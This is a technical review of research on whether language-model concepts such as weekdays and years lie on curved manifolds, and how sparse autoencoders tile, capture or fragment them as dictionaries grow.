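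They also compared distances between activations with distances between the model's output probabilities, the latter measured along a curve fitted to the outputs. For weekdays, months, letters and ages, output distance had correlations of 0.89 to 0.999 with distance along the activation curve, and 0.36 to 0.89 with straight-line distance between activations. This is better evidence that the curve matters for behaviour. However, the activation curve is fitted to pass through the centroids of the intermediate days, so we would expect the model to name those days there. Whether the curve is continuous depends on what happens between the centroids.

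### A ring or seven separate points

Engels and colleagues saw nothing between neighbouring days in their original plots. But they found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it slightly towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time.

Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts but doubt the interpretation. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along a direction they had derived from early and late times, outside the circle's plane,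 changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Uncertainty about the day doesn't produce activations between the days on the circle either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days. As the two days became equally likely, it moved towards the centre instead of around the circle.

Whether steering is smooth also depends on the layer. Wurgaft and colleagues found smooth steering when they intervened at layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle at layer 2, the model's behaviour barely changed near each day and switched quickly between days. The later layers were least sensitive to small changes at the seven days, which suggests that the network treats them as separate states.

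Part of this pattern comes from the output scores of the day names. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others. Weekdays are also an unusually favourable case for finding separate states, because there are only seven. Nobody has yet run the same tests on colours or temperatures, which vary continuously, so we don't know whether they behave the same way.

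If weekdays are just seven points, their intrinsic dimension is 0, and researchers have drawn the circle through them. Bhalla and colleagues use "manifold" to mean a curved, low-dimensional structure on which activations appear to lie. They call this usage partly convention and partly hope, and leave open whether real activations meet the mathematical definition. Even seven separate points would violate the assumption that directions are unrelated, because neighbouring days lie closer together than distant ones. A list of seven independent concepts would leave out that order.

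## What a dictionary of directions does with a curved concept

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a curve accurately even though each of its atoms is a single direction. The reconstruction is hard to interpret because many sets of atoms can produce the same curve, and few of those sets contain an atom that corresponds to a whole concept. A circle in a plane is simple enough that we can work out by hand which set gives the lowest training loss.

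### Why an L1 penalty favours more atoms

If p atoms, with p at least 3, are spaced equally around a circle of radius 1 and coefficients must be nonnegative, a weighted sum of two neighbouring atoms can reproduce any point on the circle exactly. The reconstruction error can therefore be zero for any such p, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes a small dictionary from a large one.

The size of the penalty follows from a short calculation, which is this report's own. Let h = π/p be half the angle between neighbouring atoms, and let φ be the angle between the point and the line halfway between its two atoms. Measured along that line, each atom has length cos h and the point has length cos φ, so

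(z₁ + z₂) cos h = cos φ.

The L1 norm of the code is therefore cos φ / cos h. Averaging over all φ from −h to h gives

mean L1 norm = tan(π/p) / (π/p).

This falls towards 1 as p grows. It can't go below 1, because a weighted sum of unit-length atoms is never longer than the total of their coefficients. The table also gives the mean squared error when the code may use only the nearest atom.

| Atoms on the circle | Mean L1 norm, two atoms | Mean squared error, one atom |
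|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 0.293 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 |

Four atoms already reconstruct the circle perfectly, but increasing the number to 24 lowers the L1 penalty by a fifth. The last column shows that a limit on the number of active atoms also favors a larger dictionary. If an activation contains so many concepts that a TopK code can use only one atom for the circle, adding atoms to the dictionary reduces the error. The extra atoms reveal nothing new about the concept in either case.

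In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on this circle. As the number of atoms rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each atom responded to a shorter arc and the total loss fell slightly. The loss kept falling until there were dozens of atoms on the circle. For hollow spheres in higher dimensions, it kept falling up to at least 10,000 atoms.

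A trained encoder gains less from the extra atoms than the formula suggests, because a ReLU encoder can return the exact two-atom codes only when p is 4. Suppose there are eight atoms, and each has the right coefficient in its own direction and a coefficient of zero in its neighbours' directions. Halfway between two atoms, the reconstruction is then 37% too long. Training has to balance this error against the lower penalty.

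Michaud and colleagues also found that tiling stops when the distance from the centre varies. When they let it range from 0.5 to 2 instead of fixing it at 1, the loss stopped improving at about two atoms per dimension, or four for a circle. The four atoms probably act as a pair of axes, with one atom for each end of an axis. Michaud and colleagues call this result the strongest argument against the worry that curved concepts use up large numbers of atoms, since activations in real models also vary in their distance from the centre.

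The encoder's fixed threshold probably explains the result. An atom whose encoder weights have length 1 needs a threshold below 0.5 to respond at a distance of 0.5. At a distance of 2, it is then active over at least 151 degrees of the circle, so it can't specialise in a short arc. JumpReLU also has fixed thresholds, and it stopped at about the same number of atoms. A TopK encoder without a bias of its own ranks atoms by direction alone, so this would not stop it from tiling.

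### The conflict between nonnegative codes and recovery guarantees

Nonnegative codes need at least three atoms to cover a plane, but any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, which conflicts with the conditions for recovering a code. The same problem arises in higher dimensions, since covering n dimensions takes at least n + 1 atoms, as Hare and Song (2015) note in *On the Cardinality of Positively Linearly Independent Sets*.

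The following argument, also this report's own, shows that the conflict doesn't depend on keeping the atoms in the plane:

1. Take a point x on a circle centred at the decoder bias, and the opposite point, −x. (Measure both from the bias.)
2. Suppose each has an exact nonnegative code with at most k active atoms.
3. Add the two codes. No entries can cancel, because none are negative, so the result is a non-zero code with at most 2k active atoms.
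4. This code produces x − x = 0.

The dictionary maps a non-zero code to zero, so the restricted isometry property (RIP) fails at sparsity 2k, the level that the recovery guarantees require. Allowing some reconstruction error hardly helps. If each code uses two atoms and reconstructs its point with an error of 10% of the radius, the RIP constant δ is still at least 0.95, far above 0.41, the level below which L1 recovery is guaranteed.

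The coherence condition also fails. Among any three atoms in a plane, some pair has an absolute cosine similarity of at least ½, so the guarantee covers only codes with one active atom, but most points on the circle need two.

None of this prevents accurate reconstruction. With three or four evenly spaced atoms, each point has only one exact code with two nonnegative coefficients. With five or more, each point has several such codes, so tiling a circle produces the ambiguity that Nelson and colleagues constructed with four atoms in a plane. For example, with eight atoms, the point at 22.5 degrees is the sum of 0.54 times each of its neighbouring atoms, at 0 and 45 degrees, or of 1.31 times each of the atoms at −45 and 90 degrees.

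The argument needs only a pair of opposite points, so it also applies to a straight concept with two poles, such as cold and hot on either side of the decoder bias. The problem comes from requiring nonnegative coefficients, not from curvature. Two perpendicular atoms with signed coefficients would avoid it because they don't overlap.

A circle can also escape the conflict if its centre is far enough from the decoder bias. This is plausible for a concept that is usually absent, because the activation may contain a shared "some weekday is present" component in addition to the position on the circle. Let that component have length c, at right angles to the circle's plane, and let the circle have radius r. Point three perpendicular atoms so that they make equal angles with the shared component. Each coefficient is then c/√3 plus a term that varies between −r√(2/3) and r√(2/3) as the point moves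 round. All three coefficients stay nonnegative if

r/c ≤ 1/√2, or about 0.71.

A small, distant circle therefore needs only three atoms, and their coherence is zero. Larger circles need atoms that are further apart. In this symmetric arrangement, the coherence condition for three active atoms fails once the radius reaches the offset.

Even where this solution exists, the L1 penalty favours tiling. For a radius of 1 and an offset of 1.41, the coefficients of the three perpendicular atoms always add up to 2.45, while a single atom aligned with the point needs a coefficient of only 1.73.

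In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun cite the sign restriction as one reason for grouping atoms into blocks. A ReLU would confine each block to a cone instead of its full subspace, so they leave it out. They report that removing the ReLU mattered in every version of the method.

### Subspace capture

Bhalla and colleagues call the tidy solution subspace capture. An SAE captures a manifold of embedding dimension q if the contributions of one fixed group of q atoms are enough on their own to reconstruct every point on it to within some small error. The atoms then work as coordinate axes. They don't have to mean anything individually, but anyone who knows the group can recover the whole shape from its coefficients.

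Their theorem gives conditions under which this happens. Suppose that the dictionary contains q atoms that span exactly the flat space containing the manifold, and that its coherence is below 1/(2q − 1). If the SAE reconstructs every point with an error of at most λ, it captures the manifold with an error proportional to λ. (This λ has nothing to do with the L1 penalty.)

The proof builds on Tropp's result for orthogonal matching pursuit:

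1. Subtract the manifold's offset from the origin. Each point now has a unique code that uses only the q atoms in the group.
2. Because the coherence is low enough, orthogonal matching pursuit selects atoms from this group, and any coefficients outside it add up to at most a constant times λ.
3. Removing those outside coefficients changes the reconstruction by no more than their total, since every atom has length 1.

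The constant grows without limit as the coherence approaches 1/(2q − 1).

The theorem assumes that the dictionary already contains the right atoms, so it doesn't show that training will find them. It also assumes that orthogonal matching pursuit computes the codes, whereas an SAE predicts them in one pass. The result depends on this second assumption because an overcomplete dictionary has many exact codes for the same point, so low error alone would not rule out codes that use other atoms.

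Orthogonal matching pursuit also produces signed coefficients. If coefficients must be nonnegative, two perpendicular atoms can exactly reconstruct only a quarter of a centred circle. They explain half of the circle's variance if the code approximates every other point by the closest one it can reach. An ordinary SAE that reconstructs the whole circle accurately can't meet all of the theorem's conditions, because the theorem requires coherence below ⅓, and covering the circle with nonnegative combinations of atoms in the plane requires coherence of at least ½.

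Finally, the theorem covers one manifold at a time and puts its offset into the decoder bias. An SAE has only one decoder bias, which can't absorb a different offset for each combination of active concepts. When several manifolds are present, the coherence must also be low enough for all their atoms together. For example, four circles need eight atoms, which lowers the limit from 0.33 for one circle to 0.067.

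### Tiling, shattering and dilution

The alternative is tiling, in which different atoms respond to different regions of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues compare tiling to neurons in the hippocampus that each fire in one part of an animal's surroundings and together encode its location.

Shattering is tiling in which the regions hardly overlap, so moving along the manifold switches one atom off and the next one on. With 24 atoms on a circle and one active at a time, each atom covers 15 degrees. The number of atoms depends on how finely they divide the manifold and can be far larger than its embedding dimension.

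In dilution, the atoms overlap much more. If each of the 24 atoms is active over 90 degrees instead of 15, six are active at a typical point. These six are largely redundant, but the set changes gradually around the circle, so no small fixed group can represent all of it. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the main problem for interpretability. A diluted manifold has neither an atom for each region, as a shattered one does, nor a compact set of axes, as a captured one does.

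All three can have the same reconstruction error. They differ in how many atoms a manifold needs in total and which of those atoms are active together.

### A test with 48 known shapes

To see which solution training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from known shapes. They used six variants of each of eight kinds (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments). They centred every shape, scaled it to the same average size and placed it in a random orientation in 128 dimensions. Each test activation was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise.

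They then trained TopK autoencoders with 512 atoms on two million activations, with values of k from 3 to 25. To measure capture, they took all the test activations that contained a given shape and did the following:

1. Pick the atom whose direction explains most of the variance in the shape's true contribution.
2. Remove what it explains and pick the next atom, until the group has about as many atoms as the shape's embedding dimension.
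3. Set all other coefficients to zero, decode the result, and measure how much of the true contribution it explains.

The capture score peaked near k = 4. But grouping the atoms with a statistical model of which ones are active together gave clean groups, one per shape, only when k was about 8 to 16. This looks contradictory, because a captured shape should have an obvious group of atoms.

The capture score limits the size of the group and uses the true shape to choose its members. The grouping method has no size limit and ignores the sizes of the coefficients. A shape split across twelve atoms could therefore score badly for capture and still form a clear group.

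Counting dimensions explains the values of k. The eight kinds of shape have an average embedding dimension of 2.6, so fully reconstructing four of them takes about 10.5 active atoms. At k = 4, only one atom is active per shape. The best few atoms can then account for much of what the SAE represents about a shape, but they can't supply both coordinates of a circle at once, so the peak can't indicate complete capture. Atoms for the same shape are also rarely active together, and Bhalla and colleagues observe that different shapes share atoms at low k, which blurs the groups. When k is between 8 and 16, each shape gets two to four active atoms, roughly the number required to reconstruct it. At higher k, the surplus atoms split shapes into fragments and the groups break up.

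The design made capture harder because the shapes were centred and had no offsets. Nonnegative codes therefore could not use the workaround available for a displaced circle, and a shape with embedding dimension q needed at least q + 1 atoms. Covering all 48 shapes this way takes 174 atoms, which leaves more than 300 of the 512 free for tiling. In another respect the design made capture easier. The embedding dimensions add up to 126, just under the 128 available, so the test does not reach superposition as Bhalla and colleagues define it. Even so, the coherence guarantee for 512 atoms in 128 dimensions covers at most seven active atoms, fewer than the 10.5 needed on average.

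In a similar experiment, Fel and colleagues also found that a standard SAE fragments the shapes. They compared a TopK autoencoder's best group of atoms for each shape with the blocks of atoms learned by other methods. The SAE's group explained about 53% of a shape's variance, while the blocks explained 93–97%. The artificial data suited the block methods because it was built as a sum of low-dimensional shapes, which is the structure those methods assume, but the result shows that the activations contained the information.

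### Weekdays, years and temperatures in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 SAEs on real activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms and came in five types: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which must also reconstruct the activation from smaller parts of its dictionary. The main analysis used only the 16 SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

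They repeated the capture test on the concepts from their survey, such as colours, ages and days of the week. On average, the explained variance rose as they added atoms, and levelled off only at a group size well above the embedding dimension. They conclude that these SAEs dilute the concepts instead of capturing them.

This is good evidence against compact capture, but it probably overstates how many atoms the concepts themselves need. Nobody knows the true contribution of a concept in Llama, so any other variation in the prompts can count as part of it. For instance, the weekday prompts also varied the time of day, so some of the extra atoms may represent the time.

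On the weekday circle, different atoms were most active for different days, a simpler pattern than the word "dilution" suggests. The boundaries between atoms depended on angle in TopK SAEs and were flat in L1 SAEs, as Hindupur and colleagues' theory predicts.

Years produced a different pattern. Most SAEs learned some atoms that were active for one final digit, so they repeated every ten years instead of covering a single stretch of the timeline. Other atoms carried information about the decade. Combining an atom for years ending in 7 with one for the 1980s picks out 1987, so ten digit atoms and twenty decade atoms could cover two centuries without an atom for every year.

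This code is compact, and it resembles the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers, where one circle depends on the last digit. However, the digit atoms may partly respond to the token itself, because Llama 3.1 splits 1987 into the tokens "198" and "7", and Bhalla and colleagues used the activation at the last token.

*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from Goodfire, the company behind much of this research, gives temperature as another example, but it provides little evidence about curvature. An atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the scale, and one about extreme heat is active at the other. Nonnegative coefficients would produce two such atoms even for a straight concept with two poles, and Bhalla and colleagues list temperature as a line.

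If weekdays are really seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues' experiments suggest, tiling them with one atom per day describes them well, except that it loses their order. Dividing the surface into regions seems less natural for colours, which vary continuously.

### Does curvature explain unstable dictionaries?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that concept manifolds can partly explain several known weaknesses of SAEs, including dictionaries that differ between training runs. For example, if eight atoms are evenly spaced around a circular manifold, rotating them all by ten degrees gives an equally good dictionary, so the data don't determine where the atoms should go.

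The supporting evidence is a comparison of different types of SAE on Llama, in which the atoms matched poorly but the codes matched well on activations from a single known manifold. However, any two SAEs that reconstruct a curve accurately must preserve its shape in some form, so their codes would agree to some extent whatever caused their atoms to differ.

The best evidence for the general idea comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. Each had 16,384 atoms and k = 64. For every atom, they counted how many of the other runs contained an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About half of the atoms reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

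Together, the unstable atoms from one run spanned much the same subspace as those from another, even though the individual directions differed. You would expect this if each run learned different axes for a shared region of activation space.

But the region has many more dimensions than the plane of a circle. By a measure of effective dimension, the unstable atoms filled 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the unstable atoms would fill more than 450.

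Gerasimov and colleagues also reproduced the instability without any curved concepts. They made artificial 32-dimensional activations, each the sum of eight directions at equal strength, drawn from a fixed set of 100 directions, 20 of which lay in one plane. The 80 directions outside the plane nearly always reappeared across SAEs trained with different seeds, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding many straight concepts into a few dimensions is therefore enough to make their atoms unstable.

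The unstable atoms in GPT-2 don't look much like pieces of rich continuous concepts either. They were active less than half as often as the stable atoms, and 39% of their automatic descriptions mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for the stable atoms. Removing unstable atoms damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable atoms.

The type of SAE also affects how many atoms are unstable. At a similar sparsity, 0.3% of the atoms were unstable in a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, compared with 10% in a TopK autoencoder. Curvature alone can't account for such a large difference, because both autoencoders learned from the same activations, with the same curves in them, and L1 autoencoders also tile curves. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, though, because the ReLU autoencoder explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89%).

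In a more direct test, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) found that atoms with many close neighbours were more stable, whereas they should be the least stable if runs place their tiles differently along curves. For each atom in TopK autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, the researchers averaged its cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable atom, the stable one was more crowded about 82% of the time. The researchers had expected crowded atoms to be less stable, since a crowded region leaves room for rotation.

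This result is not conclusive on its own, because a circle tiled by four or more evenly spaced atoms would count as stable even if the atoms had rotated halfway to their neighbors, the largest mismatch possible. Each atom would still have a match in the rotated copy with a cosine similarity of at least 0.707, just above the threshold of 0.7.

Lim and colleagues largely close this loophole by checking when the atoms are active. Matched atoms had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, and the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. If the tiles had shifted by half their spacing, an atom would have overlapped equally with two atoms in the other run. Agreement was also highest among the most crowded atoms.

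These results are averages over whole dictionaries of small models, and every run saw the same data in the same order, so a minority of curved concepts could still have atoms that shift. I think the choice of axes within a shared subspace is well supported as a general explanation, while there is little support for curvature. Choi and colleagues' SAEs also disagreed across seeds on artificial data made entirely of straight, independent directions when the dictionary was large or some concepts were rare.

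### Does curvature explain brittle steering?

Steering usually means adding a multiple of a direction to an activation to bring out a concept in the model's output. Small additions often do nothing, and large ones can produce incoherent text. A curved concept would cause problems like these even if the direction were exactly right.

Take the seven weekdays on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), and try to steer towards Thursday by adding its direction:

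| Amount added | Distance from the centre | Angle | Nearest day by angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0° | Monday |
| 1 | 0.45 | 77° | halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday |
| 2 | 1.18 | 133° | Thursday (at 154°) |
| 5 | 4.12 | 148° | Thursday |

Adding 1 unit of the Thursday direction to a Monday activation moves it deep inside the circle, and adding 5 units moves it far outside without quite reaching Thursday's angle. Reaching Thursday also requires removing the Monday direction.

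Several experiments show that staying on the curve helps. Wurgaft and colleagues found that straight paths between weekdays made the model's answers jump. When they optimised the activations so that the output probabilities would change naturally from one answer to the next, the activations followed the curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) steered a model's predictions between distributions with different means. Straight steering gave outputs that no longer resembled a distribution with the intended spread, while steering along a fitted curve kept them much closer to it.

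These experiments move activations between averages for known values of a concept, whereas the explanation is supposed to be about steering with SAE atoms. An atom that covers part of a curve might work well for small changes near that part and badly elsewhere, but the experiments don't test this because they don't steer with atoms.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) steers the base version of Llama 8B with SAE directions. After each addition, a generative model trained on ordinary activations moves the result back towards what is typical. This improved the trade-off between concept strength and fluency.

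The improvement shows that unnatural activations contribute to brittle steering, but not that curved concepts make them unnatural. The paper notes that the added vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself. An addition that large would be outside the usual range even if every concept were a straight direction, because the amount of a concept in real text is limited. To separate the effects of size and curvature, you could steer with atoms for straight and curved concepts, keep each addition within its atom's usual range, and compare how quickly the text deteriorates.

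## What happens as the dictionary grows

Researchers have trained dictionaries with a few hundred to tens of millions of atoms, and the larger ones reconstruct activations more accurately. The extra atoms could lower the error by representing concepts that were too rare to get an atom in a smaller dictionary, in which case the larger dictionary is closer to the true one. But they could also lower it by subdividing what the smaller dictionary already covered, as when 24 atoms replace four on a circle, and then the larger dictionary may be further from the true one.

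### Extra atoms as rarer concepts

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the fullest case for the first account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They postulate that every activation is exactly Dz, where the true dictionary D has M atoms and each code z has at most K non-zero entries, all positive. (M and K are properties of the network, unlike m and k, which the user of an SAE chooses.) The dictionary must also satisfy the lower-bound half of the restricted isometry property (RIP). For some fixed γ > 0, ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries, so no two allowed codes produce the same activation.

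Their uniqueness theorem also assumes that the data are rich, meaning that every set of K concepts occurs together with freely varying coefficients. Any other dictionary that reproduces all the activations exactly and satisfies the same half of the RIP can't do so with fewer than K active atoms per activation. If it has fewer than M atoms in total, some activations need at least 2K active atoms. Earlier uniqueness theorems compared only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. For intuition, if a dictionary saves an atom by merging "tree" and "sidewalk", representing a tree without a sidewalk takes both the merged atom and another that cancels the sidewalk.

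The theorem that bears on growth, which they call the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small (m below M) and only approximate the activations. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain concept i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all the concepts rarer than the m-th most common. If k equals K and the reconstruction loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, the dictionary recovers every concept with

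pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C does not depend on m or M. Enlarging the dictionary shrinks T(m), so the list of recovered concepts grows in order of frequency, and concepts already on the list stay there.

The proof extends the argument about intersecting planes. Activations that combine the same K concepts fill a flat K-dimensional space, and a good reconstruction forces some K learned atoms to span nearly the same space. Intersecting several of these spaces isolates single atoms. This works only if no concept always appears with another.

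The guarantee is weak. If a concept's frequency falls as its rank to the power −1.6, the number of concepts the guarantee covers grows only as m^0.375, where m is the dictionary size, so a dictionary 256 times larger is guaranteed to recover only eight times as many. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered far more concepts than the guarantee covers.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only learned dictionaries that satisfy the RIP. This assumption excludes dictionaries full of near-duplicates, although nothing in TopK training prevents them. It also excludes a circle centred on the decoder bias, because nonnegative codes for such a circle violate the RIP.

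### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on embeddings of about 90 million texts. The embeddings came from two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 atoms, and k rose with dictionary size from 32 to 128.

The theory predicts that many atoms in a small dictionary reappear in every larger one. In the 4,096-atom dictionaries, 73% of the atoms for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. For comparison, the table also shows how many atoms matched when only the random seed changed.

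| Atoms (Gemini) | Matched with another seed, same size | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% |

Growing a 32,768-atom dictionary leaves only slightly more of its atoms without a counterpart than retraining it with a different seed does, so seed variation can explain most of the mismatch at that size without any splitting. At 512 atoms, seed variation explains little of the mismatch. About four in ten of those atoms have no counterpart in at least one larger dictionary, so these are probably mixtures that larger dictionaries break up.

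The atoms that persisted also tended to be more common, as the theory predicts. Larger dictionaries had a similar number of frequently active atoms but more rare ones. When Peng and colleagues instead sorted the vectors into clusters, increasing the number of clusters made all the clusters smaller. Part of this difference follows from the methods themselves, because each vector belongs to one cluster but can activate up to k atoms.

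A second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different data share the concepts common to both. When dictionaries from five training sets, some of which overlapped, were compared in pairs, 26–59% of the atoms matched. Principal components matched less often, with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%, but they are a weak baseline because small changes in the data can rotate components of similar variance.

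These results are better than the second account alone would suggest, but real activations fit the theory less well than data built to satisfy it. In simulations with 4,096 straight concepts, eight of them active at a time, about 95% of atoms had a match with a similar pattern of activity in every larger dictionary. In the real dictionaries with 4,096 atoms, the figures were 60% and 66%, even with a looser threshold. The tests also cover only embeddings of whole texts, and Peng and colleagues suggest repeating them on activations from inside a language model.

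### Splitting, absorption and the missing parent

Earlier studies had found that atoms become more specific as dictionaries grow, which researchers call feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one atom for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger one has separate atoms for the letters and the digits. Chanin and colleagues (2024) described a related problem, feature absorption. An atom for "starts with S" seems to work but does not activate on the word "short", because the atom for "short" represents its first letter instead.

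An example from Peng and colleagues shows how both can arise. The concepts "pet", "cat" and "dog" have perpendicular directions, and every relevant activation is either pet + cat or pet + dog.

1. With one atom, the best direction is a mixture, (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6. It is active for both animals, so it looks like a "pet" atom.
2. With two atoms, the best directions are (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2. They reconstruct everything exactly with one active atom, and no atom is active for all pets.
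3. With three atoms, the dictionary can hold the true directions, and "pet" returns, provided k is at least 2.

Peng and colleagues found this pattern with words beginning with "a". For each dictionary size, they took the atom that best detected the letter and measured how often it responded to words with particular first two letters.

| Atoms | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
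| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle dictionary has separate atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as", each including some of the general "a" direction. On average, dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms were best at detecting both broad and narrow categories. This held for first letters, countries and continents, and levels of biological classification.

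However, k increased along with the dictionary. When Peng and colleagues used k = 128 at every size, the dip disappeared. The parent concept went missing at intermediate sizes because the code was too sparse to include both parent and child, so its return is better evidence about the effect of k than about the effect of adding atoms.

An L1 penalty favours absorption at any dictionary size. Suppose an activation is 2 pet + 1 cat. The true directions represent it with an L1 norm of 3, while the atoms "pet" and (pet + cat)/√2 represent it with coefficients of 1 and 1.41, for a norm of 2.41. When the two concepts are equally strong, the "pet" coefficient falls to zero, so the "pet" atom doesn't activate for a cat. TopK with k = 2 allows both solutions equally, since each uses two atoms at most. Peng and colleagues' theorem for parent and child concepts avoids the problem by letting the child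 sometimes be stronger than the parent, because the second solution would then need a negative coefficient.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves a more general result for ideal codes with an L1 penalty. The result uses one atom's coefficients, shifted so that their average is zero and scaled so that the lowest value is −1. At an optimum, the negative of that atom's cosine similarity with a second atom must lie within the range that these scaled values take when the second atom is off. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, its scaled value is always −1 when "dog" is off. Their cosine similarity would then have to be 1, so two distinct atoms can't have this relationship at an optimum.

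Dorrell checked an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of atoms. Violations appeared on French and German text and on code, which differ from the training data. The absence of strict hierarchies in such a dictionary therefore reflects the training objective and doesn't show that the network lacks them. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs in their largest Gemini dictionary, but they used TopK and only required the parent to be active about 70% of the time the child was.

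Extra atoms can also fail to help because training gets stuck. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider two concepts, two atoms and k = 1. If the first atom has the larger pre-activation for both concepts, it settles on a weighted average of their directions. The second atom is dead, and small updates can't make its pre-activation the larger one for either concept. Tang and colleagues call this feature absorption because one atom represents two unrelated concepts, but Chanin and colleagues use the term for an atom that represents a broad concept and fails to activate on some examples of it.

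### One atom for every datapoint

Dorrell shows that, with unlimited atoms, one optimal solution for an L1 autoencoder gives every datapoint its own atom. If an activation uses two atoms with different directions, a single atom pointing straight at the reconstruction gives the same reconstruction with a smaller L1 norm. Activations on the same ray from the decoder bias can share an atom, and those very close to the bias need none.

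This matters little for a single straight concept. Its values all lie on one line, so splitting stops at one atom, or at two if the concept varies on both sides of the bias. But sparse coding assumes that activations are sums of several concepts. Suppose there are 100 perpendicular concepts that always occur two at a time, each with strength 1. A dictionary of 100 atoms recovers the concepts and encodes every activation with an L1 norm of 2. A dictionary with an atom for each of the 4,950 pairs lowers the norm to 1.41, but none of its atoms is a concept. If the strengths vary, each ratio between them gives a different direction, so there is no limit to how many atoms the dictionary could add for these combinations.

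The L1 objective can eventually reward subdivision even when every concept is a direction. The full limit is far from practice because researchers train on hundreds of millions of activations or more, and a single-pass encoder could not produce arbitrary codes anyway. Dorrell's argument also depends on the L1 penalty, since under TopK with k = 2 the dictionary of 100 atoms already has zero loss.

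### Visual concepts in fragments

Subdivision can have another cause in images. As described earlier, an ordinary autoencoder's objective treats the patches of an image as independent. One atom for the whole of a lawn therefore gets no credit over several atoms that cover scattered parts of it. Mencattini and colleagues changed this in three ways:

1. An encoder predicts part of each patch's code from the neighbouring patches alone.
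2. A second encoder, with its own atoms, represents whatever the first part fails to reconstruct.
3. The loss penalises differences between neighbours in the first part of the code, and similarities in the second.

On the vision model DINOv2, with TopK, the score of each object class's best atom rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of a supervised detector's score. The codes also followed object boundaries more closely. Reconstruction worsened most in fine detail. The share of variance explained fell by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image and by 0.37 for those that change quickly.

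The DINOv2 improvement came from combining the new penalty with an encoder that uses neighbouring patches. On artificial data, the penalty alone improved the match between true and estimated supports by up to 6.9 percentage points. The study compared dictionaries of the same size, so it shows that concepts fragment, but not that they fragment further as m grows.

### How many atoms a curved concept can absorb

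Michaud and colleagues treat the growth of a dictionary as a budgeting problem. They assume that each atom serves one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. The second assumption rules out superposition, but it makes the total loss a simple sum,

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(mᵢ), with Σ mᵢ = m,

where mᵢ is the number of atoms given to concept i and Lᵢ is the loss when that concept is present. The best allocation follows in a few steps:

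1. If every concept is simply on or off, a second atom for the same concept is useless. The dictionary covers the m most common concepts, as in the first account.
2. If the concepts are curved, suppose that each loss falls as mᵢ^−β. One more atom for concept i then saves about β pᵢ mᵢ^−(1+β).
3. At the optimum, this saving is the same for every concept, or moving an atom would help. So mᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)).
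4. Let frequency fall with rank as i^−(1+α). Then mᵢ falls as i^−(1+α)/(1+β), and concepts whose share drops below one atom go undiscovered.

The threshold is at α = β. The number of discovered concepts grows in proportion to m when β > α, but only as m^((1+β)/(1+α)) when β < α. In the second case, the most common concepts take up a fixed share of the dictionary as it grows. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, making the dictionary ten times larger yields five times as many concepts, and the most common concept takes up about a third of the atoms.

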